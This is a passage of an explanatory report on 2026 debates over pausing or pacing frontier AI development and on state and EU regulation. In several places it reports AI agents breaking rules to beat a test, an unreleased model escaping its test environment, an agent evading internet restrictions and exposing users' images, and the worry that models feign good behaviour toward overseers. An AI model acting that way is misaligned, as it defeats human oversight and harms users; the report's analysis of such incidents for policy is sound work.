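In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of scholars who study how states and companies govern the internet, replied that no such option exists. It argued that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. The United States, China, Russia, India and others would not trust each other enough to stop, and would not open their best technology to foreign inspectors. Each would gain by cheating, and even if inspectors caught a violation, nobody could force a large power to comply.

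Anthropic had offered to research ways of verifying a slowdown, but the group doubts that this addresses the obstacle. Its members once tried to help create a neutral international organisation to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that everyone knew what to do but rival states would not commit to doing it.

A halt would not yet need the cooperation of every government and every firm because, as PauseAI points out, so few companies make advanced chips. But the number of possible developers will grow as training methods become more efficient and chips become cheaper. A model that needs a vast data centre today will eventually need much less hardware. Astral Codex Ten extrapolates this trend to a time, perhaps decades from now, when somebody could train a cutting-edge model on a laptop. A halt could therefore be feasible for some years but impossible to maintain for ever, which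 is a problem for a permanent ban but hardly one for a two-year pause.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, expected evasion long before that. She warned that laboratories in pausing countries could rent hardware abroad over the internet, and that the least safety-conscious researchers could work remotely for foreign companies. The first worry now has some official backing. Business Standard reports that shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the United States moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips.

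### How much power enforcement would take

The Internet Governance Project adds that an effective pause would involve systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. Taken together, its two objections are that governments would enforce a halt either too weakly to matter or too harshly to be tolerable. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the White House's AI Action Plan, has asked how authoritarian a world with a pause treaty would have to be, according to a commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation. Belrose also feared war, since a country that had stopped might be tempted to attack one that had not.

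Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks it is silly to worry that a halt would lead to world dictatorship. In his view, global treaties fail because countries don't sign them or the treaties don't work, and voters who would support a ban on giant AI models would turn against it once it reached their own laptops. His argument makes tyranny seem less likely, but it also suggests that a halt would not last. Enforcement could be fairly narrow in the early years, with inspectors watching large data centres and chip factories, but the longer a halt lasts, the harder it becomes to avoid choosing between intrusive enforcement and letting the halt fail.

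Continuing AI development does not guarantee a small role for the state either. The Internet Governance Project itself worries that competition with China will militarise AI, and recalls the decades when the American government tried to keep strong encryption from civilians.

### The cost of delay

Even if a halt could hold and enforcement was mild, it might still be wrong, because people would go without the benefits of advanced AI. Some would die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. Alexander points out that regulators tend to prevent good things along with bad ones, and he blames slow and costly drug approval in the United States for hundreds of thousands of deaths. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, sees the loss as economic and attributes the calls to ban superintelligence to an aversion to the risk and disruption that come with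 growth.

These losses belong on the same scale as the expected deaths that advocates of a ban cite. Imagine that advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year, so that a one-year halt costs a million lives. With eight billion people alive, the halt breaks even if it lowers the chance of human extinction by

1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1/8,000

or about 0.01 percentage points. If AI would prevent ten million deaths a year, the figure is one in 800. Even if it would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, a one-year halt would break even at about 0.75 percentage points. The sum leaves out economic growth, and it leaves out future generations, who would gain from earlier progress and lose everything from extinction.

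So a person who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks a year's work could reduce it to 9%, should accept a year's delay even on very generous assumptions about AI's medical benefits. The cost-of-delay argument is strong if a halt would not reduce the risk at all, or if it would never end. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he thought a world that never developed AI had a better than even chance of catastrophe or steep decline within a century. He favoured short, carefully designed pauses. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, warned that a pause might last well beyond its planned end date.

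The benefits may also arrive more slowly than people making this argument suppose. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss the common reply that clinical trials, which take years, hold up new medicines more than drug discovery does. If so, a year without new models would delay cures by less than a year. They think the reply is correct but incomplete, and want people to also ask how to make trials faster.

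### Learning safety by building

Belrose also denied that a halt would reduce the risk. She argued that researchers need advanced models to experiment on, and that theorising before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. A government that banned frontier work might also require approval for safety experiments, since these can reveal ways to make models more capable. Daniel Filan replied that some of the early theory had been right and had anticipated the direction of later research.

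Both could be right about the history, but the history settles little about whether to halt now. If the training of larger models stopped, researchers could still study the existing ones, which are far more capable than anything they had in 2023 and which nobody fully understands. They would run short of useful experiments only if, as Scher and colleagues expect, the worst faults appear solely in far more capable systems. Anyone who accepts that has to choose between studying those faults in a dangerous system and trying to predict them without one.

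Belrose was encouraged by developers' success in making language models behave. Her critics answered that a model might say pleasant things to the people with power over it while pursuing other goals. The July 2026 incident, in which agents broke rules to try to beat a test, gives the critics some support. It also supports Belrose's broader point, because nobody would have learned of it from theory alone.

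### The overhang

Chip factories would keep running during a halt to training, so developers would end it with more computing power than they had at the start, and could use it all at once. People in the field call this stored-up capacity an overhang.

Suppose a pause lasts one year, and the computing power available for the largest training run starts at 1 unit and doubles every six months.

| Month | Largest run without a pause | Largest run with a pause |
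|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 4, as the pause ends |

A pause of T months with a doubling time of d months allows a 2^(T/d)-fold jump. If the doubling time is six months, a one-year pause allows a fourfold jump and a two-year pause allows a 16-fold jump.

At month 12 the model is no bigger than it would have been without the pause. But the pause removes the model of size 2, which developers would have spent six months testing and using before they moved on. If dangers grow gradually with size, people would have noticed them in this intermediate model. Better training methods could make the jump larger. If researchers doubled what they could get from each chip during the year, the effective jump would be a factor of 8.

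How much this matters depends on the size of the jump, and a fourfold jump is not enormous. On these assumptions, a pause would have to last about 20 months to allow a tenfold jump, which is the difference between the training limits in the draft treaty and the Sanders–Casar bill.

Governments could also restore the skipped intermediate step by raising the limit gradually. They might allow runs of size 2 when the pause ends, 4 three months later and 8 three months after that. Developers would catch up with the hardware by month 18 without ever more than doubling the size of a run. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage anything so orderly. She expected pressure to lift the pause as fast as possible as countries outside it caught up.

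The other remedy is to stop the build-up of chips too. The data-centre bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would partly do this by keeping American capacity close to 1. The Washington Free Beacon attacks the bill for letting other countries surpass American companies, and it has a point, because limiting capacity would shrink the American lead as well as the domestic overhang.

### AI as a normal technology

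Some opponents of a halt reject the premise that a system beyond human control is coming. The Internet Governance Project disputes that recursive self-improvement would produce an autonomous, all-powerful AI. It also notes that three years after the 2023 letter, humanity has survived and unemployment is low. This is weak evidence, because the letter's signatories were worried about systems more powerful than those in use since then.

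Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, have developed the most influential version of this view. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were "normal" technologies that still transformed society. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own. They expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast models improve.

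They conclude that society should mainly work on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, for instance by patching software quickly or keeping institutions in working order. They give limits on development much lower priority. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, reasons that if they are right, rules written now for superintelligence would address the wrong problem. The reviewer notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

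In 2026 the two kept the thesis but took the possibility of a sharp break more seriously. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. The November statement with Bommasani announces a research organisation, STABL, whose first research question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when a model behaves badly or is in the wrong hands. They conclude that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that agents wrote in the first tests. They plan to repeat the tests regularly, and newer models have come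 out since.

Kapoor and colleagues' latest position on slowing down is milder than their reputation. They criticise those who rely on slower capability gains as the main way to keep society safe, but they accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

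In the 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology*, one critic suspects that the thesis is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that doesn't make it false, and the July incident is a better test. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on organisations being slow to adopt technology, but agents can break into a company's systems whether or not the company has adopted them, so at least one route to harm avoids that bottleneck. On the other hand, Hugging Face used AI in its own defence, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

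Resilience works only if society can recover from the worst failure, and Scher and colleagues doubt that it could recover from one involving superintelligence. Looking for early signs of self-improvement is a sensible response to that doubt, but a warning helps only if someone can then slow development. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have some reason to want the option to slow down that Anthropic asked for in June, even if they hope never to use it.

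### If rivals stopped too

If every country able to build frontier models agreed to stop, and each could verify that the others had, the arguments made by opponents of a halt would hold up very differently.

| Argument | Cannot or should not | If all serious rivals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| China would take the lead | Should not | Fails |
| States would refuse or cheat | Cannot | Fails for as long as they comply |
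| Enforcement needs intrusive power | Should not | Survives, since inspectors would need access abroad |
| Delay costs lives and growth | Should not | Survives and grows |
| Safety comes from building | Should not | Survives |
| An overhang would build up | Should not | Survives unless the halt covers chips |
| The feared systems are hypothetical | Should not | Survives |

Trump's stated reasons are those in the first and last rows of the table. If China offered a halt that Americans could verify, his only remaining reason would be his assurance that robots are not going to take over the world. But people who oppose a halt for the sake of medicine or liberty would have more to fear if China joined, because no country would be left to develop what the others had given up.

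## The case for slowing the frontier together

During 2026 a middle position emerged, mostly among people who build frontier models. Its supporters agree with advocates of a ban that capabilities are advancing faster than safety work, but agree with opponents that a full stop is unrealistic. They want the leading companies to slow down together for long enough to study their models and fix the faults they find.

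### Anthropic asks for an option

Anthropic opened this debate on 4 June with *When AI builds itself*, most of which is evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. In May, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

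Claude was weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path. The best model's suggestion beat the researchers' choice 64% of the time in April, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. But where the researchers had already chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

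Anthropic asked for the *option* of a global pause, which it expected to use only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably paused too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, instead reported that it was urging a pause. Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. It also said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it left all three open. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, agreed with Anthropic's warning but said the company had understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling them.

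### The employees' letter

The July letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks the American government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). It doesn't say when to use those tools.

By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to the software blogger Willison (2026). The signatories included Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Based on figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026), about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. These percentages are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, judging by the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir,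 2026).

The signatories did not all want the same slowdown. Dean Ball signed even though he has worried about how authoritarian a world with a pause treaty would be. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he and most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". On this view, progress would keep accelerating, but less than it otherwise would. Another person in the same discussion liked the idea of a speed limit but had "no idea" how to measure or impose one.

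### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these faults directly. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Belrose similarly argues that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on, but Amodei sees this as a reason to slow down now that such models exist.

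Two developments changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the July incident showed what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He said similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

Amodei's first step is for each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. He considers this the key step for verification, since rivals have little reason to trust a company's promise to slow down if nobody independent can see its training runs.

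The second step is for companies in democratic countries to adopt common limits. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The third step, an approach to authoritarian governments, depends on how far anyone can verify compliance. Amodei doesn't insist on this order, but the first step was the only one Anthropic could take alone and the only one it committed to.

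### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies at the end of September, about two weeks after he called the warnings about AI a hoax. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The executives who met Trump came from SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*.

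Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the Accord creates no legally binding rules, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Developers that did not sign, including those in China, have made no promises.

Amodei later said that the Accord advocated measures similar to his embedded evaluators. Such measures would help with his first step, but the reported commitments cover how companies oversee their models, and a company could meet them while training as fast as it liked. Trump backed building more data centres at the same time.

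### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further and outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the industry newsletter *AI*, Parekh (2026) summarises the law's five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What companies would face | Power to hold a model back |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | None by itself |
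| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by the government or licensed outsiders | Testers could block a release or internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | None by itself |
| Speed limit | A wait before a significantly more capable model may help to improve the next one | The wait |
| Pacing | Capability thresholds tied to safety and security | A model that crosses one without matching safeguards could not be trained or deployed |

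Unlike rules that begin at release, these would have covered the research prototype behind most of the July attack. The second and fifth principles could also stop a model, at least for a time, so pacing is closer to a conditional pause than Amodei's language suggests.

He wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they comply. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports both points, though he disagrees with much else in the original essay.

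### How the speed limit would work

Parekh believes Amodei is the first head of a frontier company to propose a legal limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the proposal, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. People could examine the new model during that time.

Suppose a company needs D days to build each new model, needs the previous model's help to do it, and must wait W days before starting. Each generation then takes D + W days.

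| Days to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 194 | 240 | 270 |
| 30 | 44 | 90 | 120 |
| 5 | 19 | 65 | 95 |
| Most generations possible in a year | 26 | 6 | 4 |

The wait slows development only a little while models take months to build, but drastically if AI shortens the work to days. This fits its purpose of preventing a runaway cycle without greatly slowing today's research. The figures are upper limits on the delay, though, because a company could keep using its older models to work on the next one.

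Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds almost laughably short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of the two to three months Amodei proposes for the law would total 12 to 18 months.

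A company might also avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps, with no version "significantly more capable" than the last. The rule would need a measure of capability and probably a way to add up small gains. It would also need to define capability research, since Anthropic's version lets safety and security researchers use the new model immediately, and better tools for one kind of research often help the other.

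The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but would start the clock only when the company releases the model to the public. According to the summary in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), he argues that using a model to build its successor is riskier than releasing it, so a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model shouldn't use it to build the next one either. The starting point matters at Anthropic, where the 14 days run from the end of training. The company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, but under its own rule it could still use an unreleased model for capability research after two weeks.

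In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard had suggested something stricter for companies that want a slowdown, though he doesn't want one himself. In a thread reproduced by Willison (2026), he argued that the laboratory with the best model should not use it for frontier research at all, while everyone else should have access to it. The frontier would then stop advancing and the leader would gain no further power. Anthropic's two-week wait is a very small part of what he described.

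### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

OpenAI has proposed a way to measure capability. Developers first train a language model to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If the model gives probability qᵢ to the token that actually comes next, then over N tokens its average error is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln qᵢ

This is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Its perplexity, e^L, would be 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

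Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. This begins to answer the questions Anthropic left open in June about what would trigger a halt and what would lift it.

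Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with an average error of 1.2 per word. If one company splits each word into 1.5 tokens on average and the other into two, the first model scores 0.8 per token, while the second scores 0.6 and appears to have crossed the limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Measuring the error per character would remove this distortion, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text, and OpenAI's published scores were measured on its private code.

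A company might also manipulate its model's perplexity score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, remark that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. A developer could presumably stay within the limit by making its model bad at predicting that letter, with little loss of capability. Larsen et al. think the proposal would do some good, but less than other ways of pacing.

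The largest gap is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that scored about the same at that stage. On a general capability index they scored 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. Anthropic objects that a limit on the first stage would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

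Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, progress that now takes a year would take a little under two. That would still be a bigger slowdown than a 14-day wait produces at today's pace.

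Hours after Amodei published his November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as confidence in safety grew. Unusually in this debate, they think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. They also want companies to show they have suitable safeguards as models cross capability thresholds. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, notes that they described no means of enforcement or role for government.

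### What the companies have done

Embedded evaluators have started work. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other research groups (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. These evaluators can expose a broken promise, but they have no legal power to stop a training run.

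Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Parekh reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic could end them. The 14-day wait could also get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

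Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay gives up nearly half of a three-month lead, which is a real sacrifice. It is less clear how much the delay slows Anthropic's progress, because the company could spend the time finding better ways to train. Anthropic warns that developers could do the same during a halt in the first stage of training.

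OpenAI has paused training in response to failures. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI has since disclosed that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. According to 凤凰网, the September pause followed several incidents, including one in which an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and used public chatbot services, exposing users' images.

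The companies have found it harder to stop together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. He later took them through three proposals under discussion in the industry. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon learn how difficult it is to get every frontier developer to agree. On the third step, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit anyone's development.

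### Why Amodei rejects a pause

In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed that.

All three reasons are about whether a pause is desirable, and the first two are much weaker against a short pause that authoritarian states join. Anthropic's June document makes the better argument, which is about feasibility. It argues that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. But the same document said that a verified, temporary pause would be good to have available, and that Anthropic would expect to join one. That is consistent with Amodei's position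 only if he means a pause under present conditions, without verification.

Amodei also concedes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", although the right choices can make them very small. Absolute reliability therefore can't be a condition for going ahead. Most advocates of a ban don't demand it either. They disagree with Amodei about how small the risk must be and who decides, and he specifies neither here.

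### Objections to pacing

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and thinks that a few unconstrained companies racing for investors' money are likely to produce the worst outcomes. But Anthropic was winning that race, and Karpf doubts that the winner should set the pace. Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection by asking for laws, licensed testers and continued liability, but OpenAI's proposal does not.

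The companies' motives are also open to question. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it issued its June warning and when Amodei published his September essay. It completed the sale on 19 November, according to a photo caption in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It announced its delay 11 days later, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Investors may have thought the measures would cost little or that regulation would favour Anthropic, but one morning's trading is weak evidence for either.

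Whether pacing helps the leading company depends on the form it takes. A fixed ceiling on capability holds the leader back while slower companies catch up. A waiting period delays every frontier company and leaves their order roughly unchanged, so a selfish leader should prefer it. Expensive testing rules could also protect all the established companies from newcomers, so it matters that Amodei limits them to companies at or near the frontier.

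The plan is also weak because most of it depends on other people. Anthropic can admit evaluators and make itself wait, but it cannot force its rivals to do the same, and it has not promised to keep waiting if they refuse. Amodei relies partly on what he calls a race to the top, in which good practices at one company attract staff and push other companies to copy them. OpenAI's agreements with evaluators fit that theory, but they are also among the easiest measures to copy, because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down.

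Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's idea of the top in that race "woefully inadequate" and points out that the company is racing towards superintelligence in order to set an example on the way. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that the strategy works to some extent from second place, which leaves Anthropic with less reason to lead.

Häggström rejects slowing down as a remedy. He compares developers to people driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, without knowing where the edge is. In September he understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h, but after the November essay he revised the figure to 85. Either way, he says, they should stop the car. Amodei would answer that developers can use the extra time to learn more about the dangers by studying today's models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But this would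 not reveal the worst faults if, as Scher and colleagues expect, they appear only in far more capable systems.

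## The case for partial regulation and staged release

Partial regulation can start with a single state or company, while prohibition and pacing need many companies, and eventually many countries, to act together. A state can pass a law about dangers its legislators already understand, and a company can offer a model to a few customers before releasing it to everyone. People who favour this approach want developers to produce more evidence when more is at stake and rules to tighten as new dangers become clear, but they don't expect AI to be perfect.

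### Evidence in proportion to the stakes

Drug regulators accept side effects in a cancer treatment that they would reject in a cold remedy, and they don't ask a manufacturer to prove that its drug will never harm anyone. The California Legislature applied the same principle to AI in the opening findings of *SB 53* (2025), where it wrote that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

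In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei defends regulating AI in steps. He argues that a strict law written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, because nobody yet knew what form they would take or how to test for them. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their tests and accidents, so that legislators could later use the evidence to write stricter rules. He thinks it is now time for those rules, mainly because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview.

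This approach can leave governments acting too late. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He worries that the first government measures are already at least a year behind AI's progress. A rule against deepfakes would still prevent most of them even if it came late, but a rule meant to prevent the loss of control of a superintelligence would be useless after that loss if, as Scher and colleagues believe, nobody could regain control.

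### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the broadest law of its kind in the United States. Most of the law's duties fall on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. This threshold for training is ten times the one for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill and 100 times the limit in the draft treaty.

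Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, responds to the risks it finds, and protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessment and say how far outsiders took part. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or by evading human control. The law also forbids retaliation against safety staff who report such dangers.

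SB 53 doesn't set a maximum level of risk. A company could comply by publishing a lax threshold and staying within it. No official has to approve the company's framework, and the law gives nobody the power to stop a release. The fine for each violation is at most $1 million, while a frontier model costs hundreds of millions to develop.

The law can still make once-voluntary promises enforceable. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the July incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that threshold until it built better controls. If a company puts such a pledge in its framework under SB 53, the state can fine it for breaking the pledge. But the company is the first to judge whether it has crossed the threshold,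 and OpenAI had not confirmed that it had.

SB 53 also covers some of what happens before release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.

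It is unclear whether the July incident had to be reported. No deaths or injuries were reported, and nothing suggests a billion dollars in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies.

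### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed a stricter law and then weakened it. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers could be fined up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could ask a court to order a company to stop.

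Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December 2025, but she had negotiated changes with the legislature and signed the final version in March 2026. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the earlier text, drops the ban on unreasonably risky models and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Most of the remaining duties match California's.

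The amendment also narrowed what companies must report. Under the original text, an incident could qualify if a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested, or if technical controls failed critically, as long as this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The July incident fits that description fairly well. The final version uses California's list, but requires reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

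New York goes further than California in a few ways. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to write additional reporting rules. Large developers must also register their owners and contact details before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, even if the model is safe. However, no clause directly forbids them from operating a dangerous model.

### The European Union's AI Act

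The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, get access to models and require companies to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the largest fine for one violation in California. The Act also lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and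 fine it for refusing.

The EU has meanwhile postponed many of its rules for particular uses. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The news site Forkast (2026) sees the delay as an admission that the enforcement infrastructure does not exist, but notes that the duties for general-purpose models are unchanged.

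The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. A chatbot and its underlying model will therefore often have the same regulator. However, the Act's duties for models generally begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so they may not cover a prototype that never leaves the laboratory.

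| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Threshold for the main duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
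| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Power to withdraw an unsafe model | None | None | Yes |

### Federal pre-emption

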